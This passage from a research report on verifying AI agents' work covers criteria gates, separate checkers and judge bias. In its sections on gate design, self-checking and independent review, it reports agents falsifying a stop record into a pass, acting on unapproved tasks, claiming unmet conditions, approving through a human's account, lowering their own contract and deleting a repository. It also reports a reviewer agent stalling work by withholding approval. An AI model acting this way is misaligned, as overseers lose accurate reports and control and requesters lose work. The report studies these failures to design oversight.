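Revised criteria need checking too. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a system for improving rubrics. One model grades the same answer under the old and new criteria, and another reviews the change. The reviewer has to find a specific criterion that now fails the answer because of the known defect. A changed verdict isn't enough, since the answer might have failed for an unrelated reason. The reviewer also rejects any change that would exclude valid answers.

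The samples are worth rerunning even after a change of wording that seems harmless. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges' verdicts could be predicted better than chance from the rubric's text alone. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so this doesn't prove that wording sways judges, but it is a reason to check.

The judge can change while the criteria stay the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that upgrading to a newer version of the same model shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Rescoring the same 20 essays after each change caught four of the five shifts in the study. A company that keeps a similar set for its own work can record the judge and criteria versions together, and recheck both whenever either changes.

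## Blocking verification until criteria exist

A criteria gate is a short program that keeps the checker from running until acceptance criteria are in place. Without one, a team may keep careful, versioned criteria for some tasks and send the rest to the checker with only the original request. The checker returns a verdict on every task, and the verdicts all go into the same log.

### The gate step by step

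The gate runs after the maker delivers the work. It checks that the criteria exist, they apply to the current version of this task, someone other than the maker approved them, and each one specifies the evidence needed to decide whether it is met.

```
gate(task, work, criteria):
    if criteria is empty:
        reason = "none supplied"
    else if criteria.task ≠ task.id or criteria.version ≠ task.version:
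        reason = "wrong task or version"
    else if criteria.approver is missing or criteria.approver = work.maker:
        reason = "no approval from anyone but the maker"
    else if any criterion names no evidence:
        reason = "no way to settle a criterion"
    else:
        return run_checker(work, criteria)

    send task and reason to task.requester
    return "blocked: no criteria"
```

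The gate returns "Blocked: no criteria" before any checker has looked at the work, so the result is neither a pass nor a fail. Reporting it as a fail would send the maker to change work that may be good. The result also differs from "cannot assess", which a checker returns after looking for evidence and not finding it.

Suppose the shop owner's CSV export arrives with the new sales-tax column but version 1 of the criteria. The version numbers don't match, so the task goes back to the owner, who must approve version 2 before the checker can run. The request for "a good overview of our competitors' prices" stops at the first line and goes back to the manager, who knows which competitors matter.

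Criteria can take forms other than prose, such as a test file or a proof checker's rules. EvidenceNet's completion contract would meet the requirement unchanged, because it already specifies a query for every observation.

Letting a task without written criteria through with a lower score, instead of blocking it, is risky. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026), a proposal for deciding when an AI agent is ready for release, explains that in a combined score, good results elsewhere can offset an unacceptable defect. Under that proposal, missing mandatory compliance evidence blocks the release whatever the total score.

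Blocked tasks also have to stay in the statistics. *Take It From Here* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that take over existing software projects, marks a task "pending evaluation" while its checks are unfinished. Such a task doesn't count as a pass, but it normally stays in the total. Without a rule like this, a team could improve its reported pass rate by leaving out every task without written criteria.

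### How a mixed log misleads

The invented checker from the start of this report passed 90% of right work and 20% of wrong work, and 70% of the work was right. Suppose it performs that well only when it has criteria, and that without them it passes 60% of wrong work. Suppose also that 40 of every 100 tasks arrive without criteria. Over 1,000 tasks, the log would contain:

| | Tasks | Right work passed | Wrong work passed | Total passes | Pass reliability |
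|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With criteria | 600 | 378 | 36 | 414 | 91% |
| Without criteria | 400 | 252 | 72 | 324 | 78% |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 630 | 108 | 738 | 85% |

The pooled figure of 85% is correct for the log as a whole but not for either kind of pass. Someone who receives a single pass can't tell whether it is the 91% kind or the 78% kind.

Tasks without criteria make up 40% of the work but account for two-thirds of the false accepts. They also pass more often, 81% against 69%, so a manager who watches only the pass rate might conclude that writing criteria does harm. If their share of the work grew from 40% to 70%, pooled pass reliability would drop to 81%, even though neither the maker nor the checker had changed.

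With a gate, the log contains only 414 passes, 91% of them correct, and 400 blocked tasks. If the requesters then supply criteria for all 400, and the checker does as well on those tasks as on the others, it passes the same 630 pieces of right work as it would without the gate, but only 60 pieces of wrong work instead of 108. Somebody has to write 400 sets of criteria to get this result.

An easier fix would be to let the checker run without criteria and label any resulting pass "no criteria". That may be enough for low-stakes work. But the label helps only if every later reader and program checks for it, and a script that publishes whatever has passed probably won't. Even with the label, the pass is still too vague for anyone to show that it's false.

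The size of the benefit depends on the criteria. Asgari and colleagues gave a judge ten general checks for summaries and answers. The checks barely made its pass verdicts more reliable and led it to reject more than half of the good texts. A gate that required those ten checks would have left most makers worse off.

### A required rubric in a commercial product

Anthropic sells a version of this idea in Claude Managed Agents, its service for running AI agents. A user who defines an "outcome" describes the work for the maker and writes a rubric for the grader. The rubric is mandatory, according to *Define outcomes*, the documentation for this beta feature. The service then starts the grader in a separate context window, so it does not see the maker's reasoning. If the work falls short, the grader's explanation goes back to the maker, which tries again, three times by default and at most twenty.

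Each evaluation ends in one of five results:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `satisfied` | The work meets the rubric |
| `needs_revision` | The work falls short and the maker tries again |
| `max_iterations_reached` | The maker has used up its attempts |
| `failed` | The rubric does not apply to the work |
| `interrupted` | Someone stopped the process |

The service returns `failed` when, for example, the description asks for a reply in the chat but the rubric grades a file. This is similar to the gate's check that the criteria belong to the task. `failed` is not a verdict on the work, but a program that reads only the word could easily mistake it for a rejection, so "blocked" would be a safer name.

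Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, demonstrate the feature with a one-page brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The task listed seven topics, and the rubric defined what counted as covering each. For "named-operator economics", for instance, the rubric required a company's net profit or loss, cited to its annual or quarterly filing with the US securities regulator.

The grader rejected the first draft because it gave no figure for demand charges (fees that depend on peak power use) and cited a news article for the operator's loss. It also rejected the second draft, which cited a press release that the company had filed on the regulator's website. The third draft passed about 13 minutes after the start. Nowicki and Bhat point out that both earlier drafts would have passed if the grader had checked them against the task text alone.

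They also warn that graders usually fail by approving everything. If the rubric only requires the brief to cover demand charges, a grader can find a paragraph on the subject and approve the brief without opening a source. An error seems to have passed even their strict rubric, which required every quotation to support its claim. For the operator's loss, the final brief quotes a financial table's heading, which doesn't contain the figure.

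Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the outcomes feature raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over an ordinary prompting loop. In internal tests of file generation, success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations. These tests measured the combined effect of the rubric, separate grader and repeated revision, so they can't show how much of the gain came from making the rubric compulsory.

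### Approving the contract before the run

A team can also run the gate before the maker starts, to avoid spending time on work that nobody can check. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes such a system for AI agents that run machine-learning experiments. Chen built it because these agents often report success when the promised files don't exist.

Every task in EviBound has an acceptance contract that names the run, the files the run must produce, the measurements it must record and the status it must end with. Before any code runs, an approval gate checks that all the fields are present, that each measurement has a type and a permitted range, and that there are no placeholders such as "TBD". Three AI agents must also approve the contract, each with a confidence of at least 0.7. The agents can repair a rejected contract up to twice.

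After the run, a verification gate looks for the evidence in MLflow, a program that logs machine-learning experiments. It checks that the run exists and has finished, that every file is there, and that any required measurements are within range.

Chen compared three systems on eight tasks, running each task once per system. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

| System | Tasks Chen counts as false claims | Tasks verified | Total time |
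|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts asking the agents to check themselves | 8 of 8 (100%) | 0 | 24 minutes |
| Verification gate only | 2 of 8 (25%) | 5 or 6 | 28 minutes |
| Both gates | 0 of 8 (0%) | 7, with 1 blocked | 26 minutes |

By Chen's definition, the verification gate alone seems to have stopped every false claim. Chen concludes that both gates are necessary and that together they add only about 8.3% to the running time, but the details support a weaker conclusion. A false claim, for Chen, is a task that the system marks as a verified success although the evidence is missing. In both cases in the middle row, the verification gate checked for the evidence, didn't find it and rejected the task, so no false claim would have reached a reader.

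The approval gate also helped by catching both faulty contracts before the agents wasted a run on them. That may be why the system with both gates finished two minutes sooner than the one with only the verification gate, although single runs can't establish this.

One of the repairs is worrying. The contract for a training task listed eight measurements, but the training code recorded only five. With both gates, the agents cut the contract to those five, and the task passed. The dropped measurements may not have mattered, but the three agents who approved the change belong to the team that does the work, so the team lowered its own standard. The third check in the pseudocode should prevent this.

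The blocked task was a chart export that passed when there was only a verification gate. With both gates, it never ran because its contract contained placeholder values. Chen counts this as a correct block, and the contract was defective, but the gate left the requester without a chart.

Chen argues that one run per task is enough because a file either exists or doesn't. One run is enough for the query, but an agent may produce the file on one attempt and not on the next. The two results tables also give different counts of the tasks the middle system verified, five in one and six in the other.

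### What auditors refuse to check

Companies sometimes hire accountants to check something other than their past financial results, such as their greenhouse gas emissions or anti-bribery procedures. The international standard for this work, IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), allows accountants to accept an engagement only if suitable criteria exist and the people who will use the report can see them. If the criteria are unsuitable, the accountant must raise the problem with the client. If the client can't fix it, the accountant must decline the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires otherwise, in which case the report may not claim to follow the standard.

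Suitable criteria have five characteristics:

- **Relevance:** they produce information that helps the intended users make decisions.
- **Completeness:** they leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- **Reliability:** different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
- **Neutrality:** they produce information free from bias.
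- **Understandability:** the intended users can understand the resulting information.

The standard excludes vague descriptions of expectations. Guidance from the accountancy body ICAEW explains that without suitable criteria, "any conclusion is open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding". One company might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints it resolved to the customer's satisfaction, and another by repeat purchases within three months. Both measures are reasonable, but they could lead to opposite conclusions about the same customers.

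To test whether a law is too vague to serve as criteria, ICAEW also suggests asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as "properly prepared" under it. If they could, managers need to write down how they have applied the law, and the practitioner checks against that document as well. The test also works for AI tasks. If a manager can imagine two very different price overviews that both meet the criteria, but would accept only one, the criteria need more work.

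When only part of the subject has suitable criteria, the standard lets the practitioner check that part, though the report may need to make clear that it doesn't cover the rest. If the criteria turn out to be unsuitable after work has begun, the practitioner must consider withdrawing. A practitioner who continues must qualify the conclusion, make it adverse or decline to give one. The standard also treats an engagement as more likely to have a sensible purpose if the intended users helped choose the criteria.

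This shows that a profession whose members are paid for their conclusions has decided they should refuse work when there are no criteria to check it against. It does not prove that the rule makes their conclusions more accurate.

### Criteria that are present but useless

The gate in the pseudocode checks only the form of a criterion. Suppose the shop owner writes "The export works well", gives "the running program" as the evidence, and approves the criterion. The gate lets it through because it exists, belongs to the right task, has an approver and has listed evidence, but it helps the checker no more than having no criteria would.

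Such a presence check takes little compute and returns the same result every time, but nobody can write a similar program to check whether the criteria are adequate. Auditors use professional judgment to balance the five characteristics, and South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, published a separate guide, *SAAEPS 1* (2018), partly to help practitioners decide whether the criteria for sustainability reports are suitable.

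Moreira (2026), in *IACDM*, learned about this limit while building a gate for AI-assisted programming. In early versions, the AI agent marked each condition as met, and the gate checked the marks. One stage required a table showing which parts of the design the agent had criticised and from which angles. In the project records, agents had marked this condition as met throughout, but the table was almost never there. Later versions check for the file itself. Moreira concedes that the gate "verifies presence and non-triviality, never quality", so a table with the right shape and the wrong contents still passes. Code now enforces only properties of form, and people judge quality.

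Language models have made the presence of acceptance criteria even less informative. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student software projects, found criteria in 91% of the specifications that AI agents had committed, compared with 73% of those with no declared author. Some students had contributed very little to the agents' specifications, and the shortest prompt asking for one was "you can write the spec".

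Model-written criteria can also pass technical checks and still be wrong. *VerusEval* (2026) tested model-written formal specifications for Verus, a tool that proves properties of programs. Fewer than half of the specifications that Verus accepted could be proved equivalent to the reference specification, although a missing proof doesn't show that a specification is wrong. In a clearer case from *VerifierBench* (2026), a model wrote a checking program that passed all the tests the model had devised for it but rejected four of nine correct solutions. The program required a value that the instructions made optional, and the model had included that value in every successful example it tried.

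A second model can check whether the criteria are adequate. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, analysed nine pieces of work from seven of their own projects, including software, books and the paper itself. In each, a model compared every planning document with a fixed list of defects. In the four projects with surviving reviews, the model found a defect serious enough to block the work in the first version of 15 of 20 documents, including every specification. Subjective acceptance criteria were the second most common such defect.

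This suggests that inadequate criteria are common even when people try to follow a strict procedure. But no one independently checked whether the defects were real, and the reviewer returned a clean report only 5 times in 111, although its instructions described a clean report as the usual answer. The review is therefore another model verdict that might be wrong. A sensible gate would run the presence check first, then show the reviewer's objections to the person who approves the criteria.

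### Keeping the gate out of the maker's hands

Most of the controls that Abdo and Brom studied were written instructions to the same model they were meant to restrain. One instruction told the agent in charge to stop whenever it found a change to a file that no task had declared. The agent recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped because of them in only four. In one of the other cases, it recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change that record to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the original entry survived.

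Approval was just as unreliable. When the agent asked whether to keep or replace some figures in a book, the authors gave a vague reply about redoing "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent treated this as consent and added four tasks to the approved plan. The reviewing model flagged them as unapproved, but the agent edited the tasks and sent them out anyway within two minutes. The authors later had the new figures removed.

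Moreira saw something similar on a platform where most of the rules couldn't be enforced from outside the model. The model's output simply stated that it had met the conditions, and Moreira withdrew that version. This was a single case without a comparison, but it supports the same conclusion. Afoud and Wu's definition of verification requires a separate controller to enforce the verdict, so the maker can't treat it as advice.

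The approver's identity needs the same protection. Manji's *Who Approved This?* (2026) found that the only approvals for 71 of 263 code changes at one financial start-up were submitted by an AI agent through the technical lead's account. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) proposes a division of rights that would prevent much of this. Under it, the maker may suggest changes to the criteria but can't approve them or write to the checks, the approval rules or the evidence.

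A strict gate can also malfunction. Moreira added a requirement that a separate process observe the tests passing, which the agent couldn't mark as met itself. In 4 of 12 projects, the tests passed but the process failed to register it. All four agents bypassed the gate and said so, which Moreira thinks was reasonable because the work was done. A gate should therefore report what it found as well as its decision, so that people can tell a missing criterion from a software fault.

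### Delay, box-ticking and exploratory work

The most obvious objection to a gate is that it can hold up work. In some scenarios in *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), which tests teams of AI agents on software tasks, an agent responsible for quality, security or reliability had to approve the work before the team could submit it, but had only its own notes to rely on. When Claude Opus 5.5 had this role, it withheld approval in 120 of 150 runs, and in 114 of those the team waited until it ran out of turns. Twenty of the stalled teams already had a patch that solved the problem. Teams using two other models usually submitted their work even when approval was withheld: in 49 of 52 such runs with GPT-6.1 Sol and 64 of 68 with DeepSeek-V3.2.

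Those agents lacked evidence rather than criteria, but a criteria gate could cause the same trouble if no one is assigned to handle blocked tasks. The pseudocode therefore sends the task and the reason to a named person. Setting a time limit, after which a person reviews the work directly, would also help.

For routine tasks, default criteria remove most of the delay. A company that produces a sales report every week can approve one set of criteria and attach it to each report automatically. Similarly, under ISAE 3000, practitioners can presume that criteria from the law or a recognised expert body are suitable unless there are signs to the contrary. Someone could attach the weekly criteria to an unusual report by mistake, so the defaults should state which tasks they cover.

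For less routine tasks, a model can draft the criteria and a person can approve them. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) notes that a developer can now draft a specification in minutes, in conversation with the AI agent that will carry it out. But if that agent misunderstands the request, the criteria and the work may contain the same mistake. It is safer to have a different model draft the criteria, and to give it an example of good work if there is one. Nowicki and Bhat recommend having a model analyse what makes the example good and turn the analysis into criteria.

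Box-ticking is harder to prevent. If people on a deadline must supply criteria before work can be verified, some of them will type "works well" or approve a model's draft criteria unread. One participant in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), a study of how developers write specifications for AI agents, expected that "nobody will be interested in reading all the things that agents created". It helps to keep drafts short and to ask the approver for one example of work that should fail, which is hard to name when the criterion is "works well". A company can also sample approved criteria every month to find out who approves empty ones.

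Exploratory work is the best argument against blocking verification until criteria exist. Someone who asks for ten product names, or a first look at an unfamiliar dataset, may not know what a good result is until they see one. Participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues discovered many of their criteria only while grading. If people doing exploratory work had to write criteria first, they would write either empty ones or premature ones that rule out the most interesting results.

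Exploratory work rarely needs a verdict. Someone who asks for ten names can read them and choose. A model can still comment on the names, such as by noting that two are already trademarks, as long as nobody records the comments as a pass. Some parts of an exploratory task may have clear criteria. For example, a program can confirm that an analysis of a dataset used every row, and the verdict should then cover only that check.

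### No controlled trial yet

No controlled study seems to have tested a criteria gate by giving the same checker comparable tasks with and without one. Moreira and Abdo and Brom both acknowledge that they had no comparison group. Chen's comparison comes closest in design, but it has only eight tasks and doesn't show that the approval gate prevented any false claims.

The evidence for having a written standard at all is somewhat better. *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026) compared AI agents that wrote software tests with and without written contracts describing what the code should do. Agents with contracts detected 41.1% of the bugs with one attempt and 63.2% with five, compared with 36.9% and 53.4% for agents without them. However, the study didn't block any agent for lacking a contract.

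In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, projects with better specifications tended to have fewer bugs for their size, though the correlation was weak (−0.183). Bug fixes made up 11.8% of the changes in the projects with the best specifications and 20.4% in those with the worst. These differences may exist only because careful teams write both better specifications and better code.

A randomized trial would be fairly simple to run. For each task that arrives without criteria, a company could decide at random whether to block it or send it straight to the checker. Reviewers who didn't know which group a task belonged to would then judge the accepted work against what the requester had wanted. The company would also need to count how long the blocked tasks waited, how many the requesters abandoned, and how many came back with criteria too vague to check, such as "works well".

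## Keeping the checker independent of the maker

The AI agent that did the work is the easiest one to use for checking it against the criteria, because it already has the files open and a record of every change. However, it may repeat whatever mistake it made the first time.

### When the maker checks its own work

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well ten AI agents check their own work. Each agent attempted the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times. Three language models read the record of each run, found the moment when the agent first had a complete solution, and noted the results of the agent's own checks of that solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that moment on a fresh machine and ran the official tests to see whether the solution was right when the agent checked it.

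The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of runs, although their basic instructions never told them to. Their checks detected 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49.4% of the errors they detected. When the checks found nothing wrong, the solution was right only 51.5% of the time, which is the pass reliability of self-checking in this study. Reports of an error were much more reliable, with 92.7% of them correct.

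Pass reliability was low partly because only 32% of the first solutions were right. The agents passed about 90% of their right solutions and 39% of their wrong ones. These figures give a pass reliability of (0.32 × 0.90) ÷ (0.32 × 0.90 + 0.68 × 0.39), or about 52%. The same arithmetic explains an odd pattern among the models, six of which appear here.

| Model | First solutions that were right | Wrong solutions detected | Passed solutions that were right | Detected errors repaired |
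|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 42% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 56% | 68% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 63% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% |

The four most accurate agents detected the smallest share of their own wrong solutions, perhaps because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. The solutions they passed were still the most likely to be correct, because more of their work was correct to begin with. A company that switches to a better model may therefore find that passed work is more reliable, even though the model catches a smaller share of its own mistakes.

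Self-checking still raised the share of correct solutions from 32% to 57% by the end of the runs. In one run, GLM-5.2 wrote a formal proof that addition gives the same result in either order, ran a proof checker on it, and replaced a step that produced an error message. The agent only had to act on the proof checker's verdict. Without such a program, an agent has to invent its own tests, which may omit a requirement the agent overlooked while doing the work.

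The 51.5% describes the agents' first complete solutions, not the ones they finally handed in. It also counts very narrow checks as passes, such as confirming that a file exists, so it partly reflects how little some agents checked. The three labelling models also made mistakes, getting between 77% and 87% of the labels right on 20 runs that people had reviewed.

### Five kinds of separation

Calling a checker "independent" can mean at least five different things, and each reduces a different error.

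| Separation | Error it reduces | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The checker starts in a fresh context, without the maker's conversation | Accepting the work because the maker's reasoning already led to that conclusion | A misreading that the same model would make again from scratch |
| The checker can't edit the work | Damage during the check, and late changes that nobody reviews | Any wrong verdict |
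| The checker is a different model | Mistakes and preferences peculiar to the maker's model | Mistakes that many models share |
| The checker gathers its own evidence | False or mistaken claims about what the maker did | A misreading of accurate evidence |
| The maker did not set the standard alone | A standard that the maker lowered or misunderstood | A standard that doesn't serve the requester |

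A checker can have some of these without the others. For example, a second copy of the maker's model in a new conversation has a fresh context but the same training, and a model from another company has different training but no evidence of its own if it reads only the maker's summary. An accounts clerk who compares an invoice with the order and the stores receipt has all five, but this is easy to miss because the bank or company arranged them long ago.

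### Separate review compared with self-checking

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding a check to an AI coding agent. (A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions.) It tested each design with seven models on roughly 30 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 30 from SWE-bench Verified, with three runs planned per task. The designs fall into four layers, based on when the check happens and who does it. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged across the seven models, and measured against the same agents with no added check. Without it, the agents solved about 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench tasks.

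| Layer | What happens | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Cost compared with no added check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions (2 designs) | The harness tells the agent at the start to run its work before finishing | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 times |
| Reminders (3 designs) | The harness repeats this while the agent works | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 times |
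| Completion gates (8 designs) | When the agent tries to finish, the harness makes it look again | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | Up to 1.76 times |
| Independent review (4 designs) | A separate model, the critic, tests the work and reports faults for the agent to fix | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

The cost of independent review includes the critic's work and the agent's revisions. It is low partly because the critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which is cheaper per token than most of the coding models.

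The best self-checking design told the agent that an automated verification had found the task incomplete, whether or not anything was wrong with the work. Agents then looked for faults and often found them, and the design gained 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench. However, such designs cost about one and a half times as much as no check on SWE-bench and up to 1.76 times as much on Terminal-Bench. A milder design, which asked the agent to recheck its work when it tried to finish or had used 80% of its time, gained 4.8 and 4.1 points at 1.13 and 1.20 times the cost.

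On SWE-bench, the best self-checking design nearly matched the best independent review design and beat the weakest, so the main advantage of a separate critic was its lower price. On Terminal-Bench, three of the four review designs did better than any self-checking design. Review also clearly led on 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game or a spreadsheet. People compared work made with and without a check, without knowing which was which. The share who preferred the checked work exceeded the share who preferred the unchecked work by 13.2 to 23.8 percentage points for the review designs, and by at most 2.7 points for the self-checking designs tested.

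A critic can catch an error that a model's own tests miss. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern that finds dates in lines of text that also contain an internet address. It tested its pattern and declared the task done. The critic then tried a line with the date before the address, which the pattern missed, and the model used this example to fix the pattern. In a run without a critic, one of the same model's 33 tests failed. The model decided that the test was wrong, revised its tests, and finished with 39 passes and no failures, but the pattern failed the official test. The model may have been right about that one test, but anyone who received only its report of 39 passes could not have known that the pattern didn't work.

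Two other runs show why a checker shouldn't be able to change the work. In a task about publishing websites from a code repository, Qwen3.7-Max was told to test its own work. It deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which removed the part that published the sites, and it never fully restored the set-up. On the same task, Kimi-K2.7-Code published some test pages during a last-minute recheck and left them there. Both runs failed, although the same models passed without the extra checking. The critics could access the working files, but they weren't allowed to change them and had to keep their experiments in a separate folder.

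The study doesn't show how much each kind of separation contributed, because the critic had a fresh context, different instructions and a different model from the maker all at once. Two of the coding models were from the Qwen family, as was the critic. They had the largest average gains from review on Terminal-Bench but only modest ones on SWE-bench, so there is no clear sign that sharing a family with the critic hurt. Testing each coding model with a fresh copy of itself as critic would help settle the question.

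### Whether the critic should read the maker's record

All four critics saw the task and the agent's changes. Two also saw the agent's whole record, including its reasoning and every command it ran. "Task-first" critics chose what to test from the task's requirements, while "claim-guided" critics also tried to disprove the agent's assumptions and claims.

| Critic | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench Verified |
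|---|---|---|
| Claim-guided, changes only | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Claim-guided, whole record | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Task-first, changes only | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Task-first, whole record | 9.5 | 3.9 |

Seeing the whole record helped both critics on Terminal-Bench, but on SWE-bench it helped one and hurt the other. On the visual tasks, it cut reviewed work's lead over unchecked work from 21.2 points to 13.2. It also made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive on the two coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend showing the critic only the task and the changes by default.

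One possible explanation is that the record helps a critic find what to check but also exposes it to the maker's reasons for thinking the work is right. A Terminal-Bench task may involve a running service or a system setting, which a critic could easily miss if it saw only a list of changed files. In SWE-bench, the patch is all of the work, so the record adds less. For the visual tasks, a critic that has read the maker's account of a working animation may not watch it. When the researchers required critics to look at the result on screen, the disadvantage of seeing the record shrank from 8.0 points to 2.2, which fits this explanation. But differences of two or three points on 30 tasks could also be due to chance.

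### What a separate critic does without a standard

Each critic first had to turn its task specification into a weighted checklist of requirements, then test each item by running the work and record what it observed. The self-checking agents also had the specification, but the extra messages they received were only a few sentences long and didn't ask for a checklist. Some of the benefit of independent review may therefore have come from the checklist rather than from separating the checker from the maker.

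The study also doesn't show that a separate critic helps when there is no standard to check against. Its coding tasks came from benchmarks with automatic tests, and even its visual tasks had detailed briefs. A critic given only the manager's request for a price overview would have to make up its own checklist. A separate checker can also be too lenient, as the evaluator in Anthropic's web-design experiment was even with written criteria.

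The results also measure how many tasks the agents solved after revising their work, not how often the critics' verdicts were right. In the standard design, the harness accepted the revised work without another review. A critic can help find faults even if its passing verdicts are unreliable, as a system for operating desktop computers shows.

### A check that doesn't see the maker's account

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that works mostly by reading and writing a computer's files directly, instead of clicking on the screen. When the agent declares a task finished, a separate checker gets the original instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping. It can't use the file editor, and it must find the requested result for itself. If it finds evidence only in an extra file that the agent created, it must reject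 the work. The agent then gets up to three rounds of checking and correction.

In one example, an agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A file in the downloads folder contained all 14, but the calendar had only eight, so the checker sent the work back. A checker that relied on the agent's report or on the downloaded file could have passed it.

The researchers tested the system with Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks. The agent reached the final check on 105. The table compares the checker's last verdict on each of those 105 with the benchmark's own marking.

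| | Fully correct | Flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 28 | 68 | 96 |
| Failed | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 29 | 76 | 105 |

Eight of the nine rejections were right, but the checker passed 68 of the 76 flawed results. Only 28 of the 96 results it passed were fully correct, a pass reliability of 29%. Of all 105 results, 28% were fully correct, so a final pass was almost no evidence that a result was correct.

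The check still raised the share of tasks the agent completed perfectly, from 23.1% without it to 26.9% with it. It sent 28 tasks back at least once, and six of these ended up fully correct. The table leaves out faults that the agent repaired after a task was sent back, so it understates how many the checker caught. Some of the "flawed" results were also nearly right, since the benchmark gives partial marks and the average score was 61.6%.

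The checker could usually tell when a result was missing, unsaved or in the wrong place, but it was much worse at noticing wrong values. Yang and colleagues found that a structural check could have caught only 14 of its wrong passes. In most of the others, the agent had misread an instruction or reasoned its way to a wrong value, and the checker, working from the same source, accepted the same answer. It did sometimes catch such errors. On one task, it worked out the status of 40 sales leads from scratch and found that the agent had used an outdated record for one of them.

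This checker had a fresh context and its own evidence, and the maker's account couldn't have influenced it. But it had no written criteria beyond the original instruction and no list of expected values. Claude Opus 4.8 produced the work being checked. The researchers attribute the failure to the maker and checker interpreting the source in the same way, which a fresh context can't fix.

### Judges that favour their own work

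Using a different model as the checker should help if models are too generous to their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked for this bias in 12 models, using yes-or-no criteria that a program could also check. They compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own work with how often it wrongly passed the work of unrelated models:

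self-preference ratio = false-accept rate on its own work ÷ average false-accept rate on unrelated models' work

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Most judges had a ratio clearly above 1 when deciding whether code would pass a given test, so clear criteria don't remove the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It seldom passed other models' faulty code, so even a modest error rate on its own code would produce a large ratio. On simpler criteria, such as whether a text contained any commas, only two judges were clearly biased.

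Some self-preference could come from a model repeating its own mistakes. If GPT-5 misinterprets a problem when it writes code, it may make the same error when it judges that code. A judge may also recognise and favour its own style, and Pombal and colleagues found a link between self-preference and a judge's ability to identify its own outputs. A majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Including accurate judges mattered more than including different families.

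*UDA* (2025), a study of judges that compare pairs of answers, found that some models rated their own answers higher than other judges did, and some rated them lower. The bias ranged from −38% to +90%, so a team that lets a model judge its own work can't correct the scores by subtracting a standard amount.

### Different makers, same mistakes

Software engineers ran into shared mistakes long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses whichever output most of the programs produce. Some engineers also tested two such programs against each other and assumed an output was right whenever both programs produced it. Both methods depend on separately written programs failing on different inputs.

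*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs. Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while their individual failure rates predicted about 126 if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

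The shared faults appeared at more than one university. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame, since they had already corrected it after an earlier experiment. Some parts of a problem may be hard in a way that leads different people to the same mistake.

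*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. It used 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs out of a million, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometry mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

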